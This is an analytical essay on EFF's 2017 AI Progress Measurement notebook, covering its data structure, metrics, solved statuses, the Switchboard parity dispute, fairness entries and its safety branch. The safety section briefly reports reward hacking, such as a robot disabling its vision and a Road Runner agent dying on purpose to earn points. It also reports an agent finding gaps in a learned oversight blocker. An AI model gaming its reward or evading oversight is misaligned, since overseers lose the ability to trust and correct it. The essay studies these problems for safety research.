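# The EFF AI Progress Measurement notebook: its data structure, problem taxonomy and open contributions

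## What the EFF project was and how it was put together

The AI Progress Measurement Project was a public record of how well AI systems did on tests from the research literature. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) launched it on 20 June 2017 as one long web page of explanation, code, graphs and tables. EFF is a member-supported digital rights group in San Francisco, founded in 1990. Eckersley, Gillula and Williams (2017), in *Comments of Electronic Frontier Foundation*, describe its people as activists, lawyers and technologists who work to protect privacy, civil liberties and innovation. The project was active only during 2017. EFF keeps the page online as an archive, with a warning at the top that it is out of date.

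Most of the results on the page are scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed test, usually a dataset with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI systems. In ImageNet, the best-known benchmark in those years, a program has to name what is in a photograph, and the score is its error rate. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, by Eckersley and Nasser, shows the best error rate in the yearly ImageNet contest falling from about 28% in 2010 to about 2.3% in 2017.

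### What EFF wanted to find out

The launch post opened with a question about the ratio of hype to real progress. EFF wanted to know which problems machine learning had already solved, which it was close to solving, and which remained exceptionally hard. There was no good single place to look up the best result on a given test, and many of the hardest problems had no datasets or benchmarks at all. EFF therefore meant the page to collect scores scattered across blogs, websites and papers, and to list problems that nobody could yet measure.

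EFF, a digital rights group, took this on to learn which types of AI it needed to start addressing on the "legal, political, and technical safety fronts". Badly designed or badly deployed machine learning can violate privacy, threaten safety and make injustice worse, and EFF thought journalists, policy makers and users should be able to see such risks coming instead of catching up afterwards. For example, Eckersley and colleagues pointed out that mass surveillance was once limited by the number of people available to sift the data, and that machine learning removes this limit. Anyone who worries about that has a reason to track how well programs recognise faces, speech and text.

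EFF also pitched the project to a technical audience. In *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project*, posted on the news site Slashdot, Eckersley called it a pilot and asked machine learning researchers for feedback and contributions. Commenters debated, among other things, whether there was any progress to measure. One objection was that computers do well only where the rules are clear, as in chess. Someone on the project replied by pointing to the data on answering questions about images, reading comprehension and learning Atari games from the screen, where the rules are either loose or hard to discover. EFF hoped people would use the data in roughly this way, to settle or at least narrow arguments about hype.

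In the project's introductory file, or README, Eckersley and Nasser wrote that they did not know when artificial general intelligence would arrive and that the project was not meant to answer that question.

By September 2017 EFF was using the results in its own policy work. Eckersley and colleagues responded to a call for evidence from a House of Lords committee on AI, and cited the project in their answer on the state and pace of the field. They wrote that the data showed rapid advances on a very wide range of problems, but gave no scores in that answer. They also wrote that there was some possibility of drastically transformative AI within 10 to 30 years, though they stressed that the future pace was highly uncertain. The data could support the claim about rapid advances, but the forecast needed more than benchmark results.

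A footnote in the same submission says that, to their knowledge, the well-demonstrated harms of the day came from comparatively simple systems, such as regression models, that institutions use to make decisions about people. A list of the best scores in AI research would not reveal those harms. A crude model that helps a judge set bail can need legal attention even though it is nowhere near the frontier of research. The project was therefore better suited to anticipating future developments than to finding existing harms.

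### The people and the money

The two original authors were Peter Eckersley and Yomna Nasser, both at EFF. Eckersley had joined in 2006 and was its chief computer scientist. EFF credits him above all with work on encrypting the web, including Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues the certificates websites need for secure connections. He left in 2018 to concentrate on the malicious use of AI, founded the AI Objectives Institute, and died in 2022. Davis (2017), in *Calling All Machine Learning Researchers*, credits the launch post to Eckersley and Gennie Gebhart, also of EFF.

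Gebhart and Owain Evans were the first contributors, and Yann Bayle and Dustin Schwenk were added later. Bayle is presumably listed for the section on detecting instrumental music, which uses a database that Bayle and colleagues had described that year. Schwenk's name appears in the last version of the page, which also has a new section on school science exams. The acknowledgements list many more people than the contributors, including Dario Amodei, Toby Ord, Helen Toner and Eric Drexler. Eckersley and Nasser particularly thanked people at OpenAI and at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, for helpful discussions while they prepared the document.

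Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that supports work on risks from advanced AI and is now called Coefficient Giving, funded the project. In May 2016, its staff talked with Eckersley and his colleague Jeremy Gillula about the security of AI systems, international governance and the research field (Open Philanthropy, 2016). In November, it made a $199,000 grant for preliminary work, led by Eckersley, on policy-relevant questions about progress in AI (Open Philanthropy, *Electronic Frontier Foundation*, 2016). The grant's purpose was broader than a table of benchmark results, so $199,000 is best read as an upper limit on what Open Philanthropy paid for the project, not as the project's cost.

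### Why a notebook

EFF built the project as a Jupyter notebook rather than an ordinary website or a searchable database. A Jupyter notebook is a document that mixes text, runnable Python code and the code's output. Readers can view it in a browser as an article with graphs, or download it, change the code or data, and run it again.

Eckersley and Nasser wrote that they had considered "a variety of things" and decided that a notebook was the most accessible format for now. They asked for better ideas and published the data in JSON, a plain-text format that other programs can read, so that anyone who wanted a more attractive display could build one.

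A stronger reason for using a notebook than the one EFF gave is that its graphs and tables are computed from the stored scores. If someone corrects a score and reruns the notebook, the graph, the table and the totals at the end all update. Anyone can also read the code that produced them, which is useful in a project about separating hype from progress. The drawback was that people who wanted to make larger changes needed to know some Python and the tools around it.

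Those tools centre on GitHub, a site where programmers keep and share code. EFF put the notebook there in a public repository, a project folder with a full history of its changes. An outsider could copy the repository, edit the copy, and send EFF the edits as a pull request, which the maintainers could accept or refuse.

### How the files fit together

Eckersley and Nasser (2017), in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, describe a layout in which most of the data sits outside the notebook:

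- `taxonomy.py` defines the kinds of record: a problem is a type of task, a metric is a way of testing it, and a measurement is one score.
- `scales.py` defines the units. The project needed several, because one test reports percent correct, another an error rate, and another the number of bits it takes to encode a character of English.
- The `data/` folder has one file per topic. There are files for vision, language, strategy games, video games, and scientific and technical problems, and the notebook also loads smaller ones for sound, speech and image generation.
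- The `scrapers/` folder holds programs that pull scores out of other people's pages. `awty.py` reads a website of computer vision results. `atari.py` reads tables of Atari scores that someone has cut and pasted out of research papers.
- The notebook itself loads all this, draws the graphs and prints the tables. It also contains the definitions of some problems, mostly in areas with few active results.

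The notebook covers its topics in order. In the vision section, for instance, one line of code loads the vision data, the next draws the ImageNet graph, and a later one prints every table for image classification. The code also adds each new problem, metric or measurement to shared lists. At the end, the notebook uses those lists to print the whole hierarchy, count the entries, draw a Venn diagram of the language, vision and world-modelling problems, and write the JSON file.

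Vision, games and language had their own files because there were results to record. Safety, fairness, privacy and the explanation of automated decisions, the topics closest to EFF's own work, have only short definitions in the notebook itself, with no scores.

Scraping saved a great deal of typing, but it was imperfect. The vision scraper printed a list of material it had not imported, including 34 results from five versions of Pascal VOC, a test of finding objects in pictures. All 34 are in mean average precision, a unit the scraper apparently could not handle. Of the 129 metrics in the saved copy of the notebook, 58 are Atari games, and one game appears twice, as "Pit Fall" and "Pitfall!", probably because papers spell it differently. EFF knew that scraped data needed checking, and someone edited the vision results by hand after the import.

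### Where the scores came from

EFF did not start from nothing. EFF said it had drawn on blog posts, on websites that track one subfield, and on review articles, and had gone to the research papers where those ran out. The archived page credits eight earlier collections:

- Rodrigo Benenson's *Who is the best at X*, also known as "Are we there yet?", supplied computer vision results. It was a crowd-sourced list of scores for classifying images, detecting objects and estimating body poses, and Benenson had checked every entry once.
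- Jack Clark and Miles Brundage had a general collection of AI progress measurements.
- Sarah Constantin's *Performance Trends in AI* was a blog post on how scores had moved over time.
- Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* was an older study of how fast algorithms had improved in six areas of computing.
- The Swedish Computer Chess Association supplied a history of the strength of chess programs.
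- Gabriel Synnaeve's *WER are We* supplied speech recognition results. WER stands for word error rate, roughly the share of words that a program gets wrong.
- Qi Wu and colleagues had surveyed the methods and datasets for visual question answering, where a program answers questions about a picture.
- Eric Yuan had compared the datasets for machine reading comprehension.

This inheritance explains some of the unevenness in the data. The notebook has 51 results for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images sorted into ten classes, and nine for ImageNet, which mattered far more to the field. Benenson's volunteers had followed datasets like CIFAR-10 for years, paper by paper, while most of the ImageNet entries are single winners of each year's contest. The number of results for a test is therefore a poor guide to its importance or to how much effort researchers put into it.

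### The three surviving versions

The notebook changed through 2017, and three versions of its text survive.

The earliest is a README in the Allen Institute for AI's fork of the repository (a copy under the Institute's own account). It credits only Gebhart and Evans as contributors and lists seven collections, without Synnaeve's speech data. It also includes the questions and answers in which Eckersley and Nasser explained the choice of a notebook. More of the code was still inside the notebook at that stage, so contributors who wanted to add a conference date had to unhide the source code and search for the right table. The fork may be connected to the science exam section, which uses the Institute's own questions and scores, but nothing in the README confirms this.

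The second is the saved copy on a personal website, which dates from about September 2017. Its ImageNet table runs to 21 July of that year, and it lacks the archived page's note on how to cite the project, which gives an access date of 9 September. It still describes the project as a pilot, and it adds Bayle to the contributors. It is very useful because it keeps the computed output, including the tables, the full hierarchy and the totals: 57 problems, 129 metrics and 1,636 measurements. A warning message in the output includes the folder name "pde", which is also Eckersley's EFF email name, so he very likely ran this copy on his own machine.

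EFF's archived page has the latest text of the three. It credits four contributors and all eight collections, replaces an earlier Atari scraper, written for a single paper, with the more general one, and adds the science exams. It also lets readers add or correct a score more easily, through a link beside each table. Brundage, whose data had gone into the notebook, later reviewed a year of AI forecasts and named the EFF project and the AI Index, an annual report that began at Stanford in 2017, as signs that people were starting to take such work more seriously. By then the EFF project's only active year was over or nearly over.

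## What a problem, a metric and a measurement recorded

### The three kinds of record

Everything in the notebook is a problem, a metric or a measurement. Strictly, a problem is the ability to learn a category of task, such as recognising speech, and not the task itself. Its metrics are usually benchmarks, and each measurement belongs to one version of an algorithm at a particular date. A problem can have many metrics or none, and can have subproblems, which form a hierarchy.

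The code for creating these records is short. This is how Eckersley and Nasser define the problem of detecting pedestrians and add one of its five metrics (I have left out a web link):

```python
pedestrian_detection = Problem("Pedestrian, bicycle & obstacle detection", ["safety", "vision"])
pedestrian_detection.metric("INRIA persons")
```

The first line names the problem and gives it two tags. The second attaches a metric, named after a set of photographs of people. A contributor records a score, which must be a single number, by calling `.measure()` on the metric. Nobody had recorded a score for pedestrian detection. According to a comment in the code, this was because the tests trade missed pedestrians against false alarms, and EFF had not decided how to turn that trade-off into a scale.

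In the printed tables, each measurement is a row with a date, a short name for the algorithm, the score, a link to the source and sometimes a margin of error. There is no column for the speed or efficiency of training. Eckersley and Nasser wrote in *AI metrics*, the project's README, that they did not track these but would love to. A few Atari rows include the training time in the algorithm's name, as in "A3C FF (1 day)" and "ES FF (1 hour)", so a program could not easily sort by it.

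### What the software had to learn from

According to Eckersley and Nasser, a metric's description should ideally give both the task that software can learn and the kind of training data it learns from. The training data matters because a program that can learn a task from a few examples has an ability that a program needing thousands lacks.

The notebook lists chess under more than one problem. The entry "Computer Chess", marked solved, belongs to the problem of playing abstract games with extensive hints. Another entry, "learning chess", is marked "?" and belongs to the problem of learning the rules of strategy games from examples.

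The clearest case is bAbI, a reading test from Facebook with 20 types of simple reasoning question. A typical question describes a few people moving around and picking things up, then asks where one of the objects is. EFF split bAbI into two metrics, one for systems that train on 10,000 examples of each type and one for systems that train on 1,000. Four algorithms have scores on both:

| Algorithm | % correct, 1,000 examples | % correct, 10,000 examples |
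| --- | --- | --- |
| MemN2N | 86.1 | 93.4 |
| DMN+ | 66.8 | 97.2 |
| EntNet | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| QRN | 90.1 | 99.7 |

The notebook marks the 10,000-example version of bAbI as solved but not the 1,000-example version, although the code gives both the same target. The best score on the smaller version is 93.6%, from the DMN algorithm. The algorithms also rank differently on the two versions. DMN+ is far behind the other three with 1,000 examples but beats MemN2N with 10,000. A single metric would have hidden these differences, and bAbI would have looked solved.

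Even this split did not cover every kind of training data. The 10,000-example table includes a system labelled as using 1,000 examples and "strong supervision", meaning its training data also marked which sentences supported each answer. This third kind of training data had no metric of its own, so the system was placed in the wrong table.

Most metrics fall short of the ideal form because their names give only a dataset and omit Y, the training data. In the table for Switchboard, a test of transcribing phone calls, a system called Deep Speech appears twice, with error rates of 20% and 12.6%. The second row's name includes "+ FSH", which stands for Fisher, an extra collection of recorded calls. The metric's name describes systems as "trained against the Hub5'00 dataset", but Hub5'00 is the test set. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata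 and colleagues, 2017), from IBM and the transcription company Appen, describes a system trained on about 2,000 hours of other calls and tested on Hub5'00.

### Who reported a score

A measurement can name two papers, the one that reported the score and the one that introduced the algorithm. For example, the 66.8% for DMN+ comes from *Query-Reduction Networks for Question Answering*, which introduced QRN, but a note in the same row credits the algorithm to a paper on the Dynamic Neural Turing Machine. That credit looks doubtful, since DMN stands for dynamic memory network and the older DMN in the same table comes from a third paper. Naming both papers is still useful, because it lets a reader see that the low score for DMN+ comes from a paper introducing a competing system, where there may have been less reason to get the best out of DMN+.

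The Atari tables show how much starting conditions can affect a score. DQN, DeepMind's algorithm for learning games from the screen, scored 3,069 on the game Alien in its original paper. A later paper on an improved algorithm reports 1,620 for DQN when the game begins with a random number of idle moves, and 634 when it begins from a position taken from a human expert's game. The notebook records all three scores under the same metric. It includes the starting condition in the algorithm's name ("noop" or "hs"), but still ranks scores from different conditions against each other.

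### Tags

Tags group problems by subject, across the hierarchy. A problem can have several of them or none. The saved copy has 13, including "vision", "language", "abstract-games" and "world-modelling", which is for problems that need some grasp of how the world works. Three more labels compare a problem with human ability, a standard that Eckersley and Nasser called very arbitrary but familiar:

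- "agi" is for things that most capable humans can do, so that an artificial general intelligence could do them too.
- "super" is for things that only the very best humans, or human organisations, can do.
- "verysuper" is for things that neither humans nor their organisations can do at present.

In the saved copy, 27 of the 57 problems are tagged "agi" and two are tagged "super". EFF used "super" for some scientific and technical problems, reasoning that only a tiny fraction of people can read research papers. No problem is tagged "verysuper", so in practice the notebook tracked things that people could already do. This fits a collection of published benchmarks, since it is hard to write a test when nobody knows the answers.

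The "agi" tag marks an ability that a general intelligence would need, but a system could have many such abilities without being general. EFF also noted that an agent might conceivably pass the Turing test before it could do everything on the list.

The code accepts any text as a tag, so the misspelling "languge" became its own category, with one problem and no metrics. This did little harm with 57 problems, but the counts by tag would have become less reliable if many more people had contributed.

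### Solved, not solved and "?"

The printed hierarchy shows a status beside each metric. In the saved copy 61 metrics are marked "SOLVED", 27 "not solved" and 41 "?".

The notebook never defines these marks, but judging by its code and output, "not solved" probably means that no score had reached the metric's target, and "?" that the metric had no target. The text gives a human level for at least two metrics. People detect instrumental music correctly 99% of the time, and the best program managed 82.5%. People can predict English text well enough to compress it to between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, and the best program needed 1.313. Both metrics are marked "not solved". CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, has no stated human level and is marked "?", despite having more than 30 scores.

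One metric measures whether a single system can solve every other solved problem in the document. EFF created it with `solved=False`, but it prints as "?", which makes it look like an open question.

A problem can also be marked "solved" while programs still make many mistakes. The harder half of LibriSpeech, a test of transcribing audiobooks, is marked solved with a best error rate of 12.51%, or about one word in eight. Presumably people do badly on those recordings too.

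### How much of the total is Atari

At the end of the saved copy, Eckersley and Nasser print totals showing 61 of the 129 metrics as solved. I don't think this means AI had solved nearly half of what the project tracked, because so many of the 61 come from one set of games.

| | Metrics | Solved | Share solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atari games | 58 | 46 | 79% |
| Everything else | 71 | 15 | 21% |
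| Total | 129 | 61 | 47% |

Each Atari game counts as a separate metric, and Pitfall counts twice because it is spelled two ways, but all 20 types of bAbI question share one metric for each training size. Researchers usually run the same algorithm on dozens of Atari games, so one good paper could change the status of many metrics at once. Most of the 1,636 measurements are probably Atari scores, since a typical game has about 20 scores.

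The effect on the tags is even larger. Excluding Atari reduces the number of solved metrics tagged "agi" from 56 of 112 to 10 of 54, and those tagged "world-modelling" from 47 of 82 to 1 of 24. The second world-modelling fraction is a much more accurate indication of how well AI understood the world in 2017.

The individual Atari records are still useful. They show, for example, that programs had beaten the target on Breakout but not on Montezuma's Revenge. But adding them up as if each game were as important as ImageNet is misleading.

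### Was Switchboard solved?

The notebook marks Switchboard as solved, with a best error rate of 5.5%. Whether the "solved" label is right depends on the human error rate, which researchers disagreed about in 2017.

The test dates from 2000 and consists of phone calls between strangers. The score is the word error rate, which is the number of inserted, missing and wrong words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. The long-cited human rate of 4% came from a "personal communication" with no supporting data, so two companies measured the human rate again. They also used CallHome, a companion test of calls between friends and family.

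| | Human, Switchboard | Machine, Switchboard | Human, CallHome | Machine, CallHome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 5.9% | 5.8% | 11.3% | 11.0% |
| IBM | 5.1% | 5.5% | 6.8% | 10.3% |

In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) measured human error rates for Microsoft by adding the test recordings to a commercial transcription company's weekly workload, without identifying them as a test. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected it. The researchers wanted the error rate of professionals doing ordinary work, and concluded that their system had reached human parity.

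IBM's measurement was more demanding. Saon and colleagues had three chosen transcribers work independently and a fourth check their work. The three then had error rates of 5.1%, 5.2% and 5.6% on Switchboard, and IBM took the lowest as the human level. Saon and colleagues wrote that IBM's own system, with an error rate of 5.5%, had not yet reached human performance by that standard.

So EFF's mark is right if the human rate is 5.9%, but wrong if it is 5.1%. The printout does not show which target EFF used, but it was probably Microsoft's or close to it. Microsoft later reported 5.1% for its own system, the same as IBM's best transcriber, but the saved copy does not include that score.

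I don't think either company's number is the correct human error rate. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017), by two researchers who had worked on Microsoft's system, described the human rate as a moving target. IBM's transcribers listened to the recordings many more times than Microsoft's did, and a larger team that could discuss its disagreements would presumably do better, so there is no obvious level of effort at which to set the human rate. The paper also found no statistically significant difference between Microsoft's system and its transcribers, so it is fair to say that the system, at 5.8%, was about as good as an ordinary professional, but not that it was better.

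Another complaint was that 36 of the 40 test speakers also appear in the training data. Saon and colleagues thought this a serious flaw, because their models were very good at memorising speech patterns. Stolcke and Droppo checked the four new speakers separately. The machine's error rate was 7.5% on them and 5.9% on the other 36. Human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, showed a similar gap, with 7.7% against 6.0%, so the four were probably just harder to understand. With only four people, though, this is weak evidence that the overlap made no difference.

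The reference transcripts were also unreliable. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, had a linguist correct them and also changed some of the scoring rules. With these changes, the error rate of a later IBM system fell from 4.3% to 2.3%, while the best of four paid human transcription services scored 4.3%. The drop of two percentage points is more than twice the gap between the human estimates of 5.1% and 5.9% that researchers were arguing over in 2017.

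None of this would show that speech recognition in general was solved. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved*, an October 2017 blog post, objected to human-level claims based on Switchboard, whose callers are native English speakers. Beaver made a similar point about real applications, especially for non-native speakers, in the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. EFF's tables contain evidence for this view. On CHiME, a test of speech in noisy places, the same system had an error rate of 3.34% on clean recordings and 21.79% on real noisy ones. Both CHiME metrics are marked "?", so a reader who looked only at the statuses would miss this difference.

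### Fairness and privacy

Three of the 61 solved metrics, two about fairness and one about privacy, have no scores. EFF set `solved=True` by hand for all three.

One fairness metric is to adjust prediction models so that their false-positive rates are "constant", meaning equal across groups such as ethnic groups. The other is to do the same for both false-positive and false-negative rates. Each metric describes a technique and links to a paper, but has no dataset and nothing to plot. "Solved" seems to mean here that someone had published a method, whereas for ImageNet it means that programs had reached a target.

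Recording methods has some merit, because the first workable technique for a task is progress and the notebook had no other type of record for it. But EFF also marked the whole problem of correcting classifiers for certain biases as solved, just below a passage in which Eckersley and Nasser call biased decisions "severe and widespread" in criminal justice, education, insurance and lending. Both can be true, since a published method doesn't help anyone until institutions use it, but the "solved" status is misleading on its own.

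The notebook also mixes up the names of the fairness criteria. The first metric links to *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, a 2016 paper by Hardt, Price and Srebro that defines them. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan:

- **Equal opportunity** means that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group. The notebook roughly agrees, describing it as equal rates of false adverse predictions. But the metric's name says "false-positive", which is only correct if a "positive" is a refusal.
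- **Equalized odds** means that both kinds of error are equally common in every group. The notebook calls this "demographic parity".
- **Demographic parity** means that the same share of each group gets a loan. The notebook describes this as roughly equivalent to "affirmative action".

A model can satisfy equalized odds and still fail demographic parity. If 60 of 100 applicants in one group would repay and 30 of 100 in another, a perfect model approves 60 in the first and 30 in the second. It satisfies equalized odds because it makes no errors in either group, but it fails demographic parity because the approval rates differ. The confusion may also have affected the links, since the second metric, on equal error rates, links to a 2013 paper by Zemel and colleagues that aims at demographic parity in the usual sense.

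The privacy entry has a similar weakness. The problem is to train a system on private data without transferring sensitive facts into the model, and the only metric is "Federated Learning", marked solved. In federated learning, each person's phone or computer trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model, not the data. However, the shared model still learns from that data, and federated learning alone does not stop it from memorising a name or a phone number. A metric like the others in the notebook would measure how many private facts someone could extract from the finished model. Without these three entries and the Atari games, 12 of the remaining 68 metrics are marked solved.

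## The problem hierarchy and its safety branch

### How the tree is built

Eckersley and Nasser filed problems under one another with a single command, `add_subproblem`. This line, for example, puts pedestrian detection under image classification:

```python
image_classification.add_subproblem(pedestrian_detection)
```

Once all such lines have run, the notebook prints every problem with its subproblems and metrics indented below it. One path through the printout starts at "Vision" and ends at a test of answering questions about photographs:

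```
Vision
    Image classification
        Image comprehension
            COCO Visual Question Answering (real images 1.0, open ended)
```

The photographs in that test come from COCO, a Microsoft image collection, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the questions. EFF marked the test "not solved".

The hierarchy is closer to a collection of small trees than to a single large one. Of the 57 problems, 22 have no parent, and 13 of those have no subproblems either, including speech recognition and translation. The printout gives no combined score for a parent problem, so a better result on ImageNet does not change what is printed beside "Vision".

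### One link with two meanings

A subproblem can be a simpler case of its parent or a precondition for solving it, and `add_subproblem` does not record which. For example, playing abstract games with extensive hints is a simpler case of playing them in general, while parsing complex conditional expressions is a precondition for writing programs. The difference matters for judging how close the parent is to being solved. Success on a simpler case suggests that the same methods might work on harder ones, but a program can meet a precondition and still be far from solving the parent problem.

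Under both relations, a program that has solved the parent problem should also be able to solve the subproblem. This gives a way to check any link in the tree, and several of EFF's placements fail the check.

The hierarchy fails most clearly where it places image comprehension under image classification. EFF marked ImageNet solved and the question-answering test above not solved, so programs could evidently classify images without comprehending them. Eckersley and Nasser themselves wrote that comprehension includes events, relationships and context as well as objects. Classification is therefore closer to a precondition for comprehension, and the hierarchy has the link backwards.

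Reversing it would still leave out language, which a program also needs to answer questions. Putting both image classification and language comprehension under image comprehension, while also keeping them where they are, would fix this. The software apparently allowed it, since the export code writes a list of parents for each problem, but no problem in the saved copy has more than one parent.

Starcraft, a strategy game about building and commanding armies, is at the end of a chain of games that need language. At the top of the chain are games that require players to invent new forms of communication, and below those are games that require both understanding and speaking a language. Starcraft is the only metric in the chain. Players in a team may talk to each other, but a program could win a one-on-one match without using language.

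The third oddity looks like a duplicate. "Writing software from specifications" and "Write computer programs from specifications" are separate problems in different parts of the technical branch. Both use Card2Code, a DeepMind dataset in which a program reads the text of a trading card and must write the code that makes the card work in a computer game. One problem has a general Card2Code entry with the status "?", and the other has separate entries for two card games, both "not solved". A contributor who updated one problem could easily have missed the other.

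Some doubts about the tree appear only in code comments. Eckersley and Nasser thought that safe exploration might be related to learning from a single example, but that it was too early to mark the connection. The data structure had no way to record a link as tentative.

### Problems without a test

The notebook reports that 34 of its 57 problems have no metrics. This overstates the gap, because the count looks only at metrics attached directly to a problem. "Vision" is one of the 34, although it has 27 metrics further down. Ten of the 34 are headings of this kind, which leaves 24 problems with no test anywhere below them. (Without Starcraft it would be 26.)

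EFF listed these problems because it wanted researchers to use the notebook to find problems that needed new datasets. It also expected to have to propose some metrics itself. For transfer learning, applying what a system learned in one setting to a slightly different one, the code contains three draft metrics that EFF had disabled. One required a system to learn a few arcade games and then play all of them. According to a comment in the code, the drafts needed a clearer specification, such as playing one named game after training on another.

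However, a blank entry could mean that a metric was missing either from the notebook or from the open literature, according to the label on the count. Somebody can fill the first kind of gap in an afternoon of data entry, but the second may take a research project. The notebook doesn't show which kind of gap each problem has.

Even so, listing problems without metrics was a good decision, because leaving them out would have removed nearly everything about safety. Researchers tend to build benchmarks where they expect measurable progress, so a tracker that covers only benchmarked areas will probably make AI look more advanced than it is. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), the first AI Index, had the same difficulty. It covers technical performance in areas such as understanding images and proving theorems, and discusses what is missing. EFF put the missing items into the data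 itself, where a program could count them.

### The safety branch

The parent problem of the safety branch is "Know how to build general AI agents that will behave as expected". It has seven subproblems, one of which has a subproblem of its own. None of these nine problems has a metric.

| Problem | What it asks for | Tagged "agi"? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resistance to adversarial examples | Not being fooled by inputs that someone has altered to cause a mistake | Yes |
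| Scalable supervision | Behaving well when people can check only a little of what the system does | Yes |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (under scalable supervision) | Learning what a person wants by working with them, instead of receiving a fixed goal | Yes |
| Safe exploration | Learning without trying actions that would be catastrophic even once | Yes |
| Avoiding reward hacking | Doing the intended task instead of exploiting a flaw in how it is scored | No |
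| Avoiding undesirable side effects | Not causing damage that the stated goal fails to mention | No |
| Robustness to distributional change | Working properly in surroundings unlike those in training | Yes |
| Bounding self-copying | Keeping an autonomous agent from reproducing itself without limit | No |

Five of the seven direct subproblems link to the same paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper sets out five research problems about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend, and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker (a side effect), or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). It might try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration), or use office habits on a factory floor where they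 are dangerous (distributional change). It also has to learn to throw away stray sweet wrappers but not stray phones, although it can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost anything (scalable supervision).

The other two direct subproblems came from elsewhere. Adversarial examples link to a paper from 2013, and the entry on self-copying has no source.

Amodei and colleagues also grouped their five problems by what goes wrong. Side effects and reward hacking come from a badly chosen goal, scalable supervision from a goal that is impractical to check often, and the other two from the learning process. EFF dropped this grouping and put all five on one level. It also broadened scalable supervision, which a code comment describes as essentially teaching machines ethics and morality. The paper defines the problem more narrowly, as one where the designer can judge the behaviour correctly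 but can't practically do so every time. EFF's broader reading probably explains why it listed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning under scalable supervision, whereas Amodei and colleagues discuss it as a possible way to avoid side effects.

Side effects had no metric because it is hard to define the "change" that an agent should be penalised for making to its environment. If the penalty depends on how far a room is from its starting state, the agent will also resist changes made by other people. If it depends on what would have happened had the agent done nothing, that baseline may itself be dangerous, since an agent carrying a heavy box could cause harm by stopping suddenly. Even a spinning fan can count as constant or as always changing, depending on how the designer describes the room.

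Other problems were closer to having tests. In November 2017, *AI Safety Gridworlds* introduced simple environments for side effects, reward hacking, distributional change and safe exploration, among other problems. The two learning algorithms it tested became quite good at earning the reward they observed, but failed where that reward did not match what the designers wanted. This was expected, since neither algorithm had a mechanism for handling the mismatch. EFF could have used environments like these to fill four of its blank entries, but they came out at the end of the project's active year.

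### What the tags say about safety

Eleven problems have the "safety" tag. Eight are in the branch above (its parent has no tags), and the other three are pedestrian detection, finding security bugs, and recognising and avoiding biased decisions. Pedestrian detection had five metrics but no scores, and the other ten problems had no metrics.

Reward hacking lacks the "agi" tag because that tag is for things most capable humans can do, and EFF thought people resist reward hacking only partially. Eckersley and Nasser gave addiction, self-deception and avoiding knowledge that might make us feel bad as examples of human reward hacking. By the notebook's definitions, a system could therefore do everything tagged "agi" and still hack its reward. But EFF did not apply the tag consistently. Pedestrian detection also lacks it, though most people can spot a pedestrian.

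Bug finding is the only problem tagged "unsafe", and it is also tagged "safety". A program that finds security flaws helps the software's owner fix them and an attacker exploit them, and EFF wrote that it wasn't clear which effect would be greater. A separate problem next to it covers getting defensive tools onto every system that matters. EFF acknowledged that this was less purely an AI problem, but better bug finding helps defenders only if they use it.

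This area now has far more tests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a cybersecurity score for language models that draws on 34 benchmarks beyond those in the organisation's general index. The score measures overall cyber ability, so it doesn't show how good a model is at finding bugs in particular. It also doesn't settle EFF's question, because a higher score could help either attackers or defenders.

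### The Road Runner example

The last version of the notebook adds an example from the Atari game Road Runner to the entry on safe exploration. Eckersley and Nasser explained that a learning agent may deliberately get itself killed on level 1 because it can earn more points by repeating that level than by going on to level 2, which it has not yet mastered. They added that human oversight "overcomes this problem".

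That claim is too strong. The experiment comes from *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), co-written by Owain Evans, who also contributed to the notebook. A person watched the agent play for the first 4.5 hours and blocked any move that was about to cause a catastrophe, which in Road Runner meant dying on level 1. The researchers then trained a second program to imitate the person's decisions and take over the blocking. Deaths fell fiftyfold, from about one in every 200 frames to one in every 10,000, but the agent still died, and it found situations where the blocking program failed.

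The method did prevent every catastrophe in two other games, Pong and Space Invaders, where the researchers had chosen catastrophes that were simple to recognise. They also tried penalising the agent for catastrophes without blocking them. In Pong, that agent never stopped causing them because it kept forgetting the penalty and having to relearn it. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method would need years of human time for some other Atari games.

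The example also shows two weaknesses in the notebook. EFF marked the Road Runner metric "SOLVED" because programs had reached its target score, but the agent gains points by dying, so readers can't tell from a high score whether a program is playing as its designers intended. Deaths per frame is a single number, so EFF could have entered it with `.measure()` instead of leaving safe exploration blank.

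One small experiment involved four problems that the safety branch lists separately: safe exploration, reward hacking, adversarial examples and distributional change. The forgetting in Pong is a fifth problem, which EFF listed outside that branch and did not link to it. A tree groups problems by category but is poor at showing how they cause one another.

### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Later researchers have linked tests to abilities without drawing a tree. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used statistics to put models and benchmarks on the same numerical scale. Most of them work at Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results. Their formula is:

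score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score about 73%, and a model two units above it about 88%.

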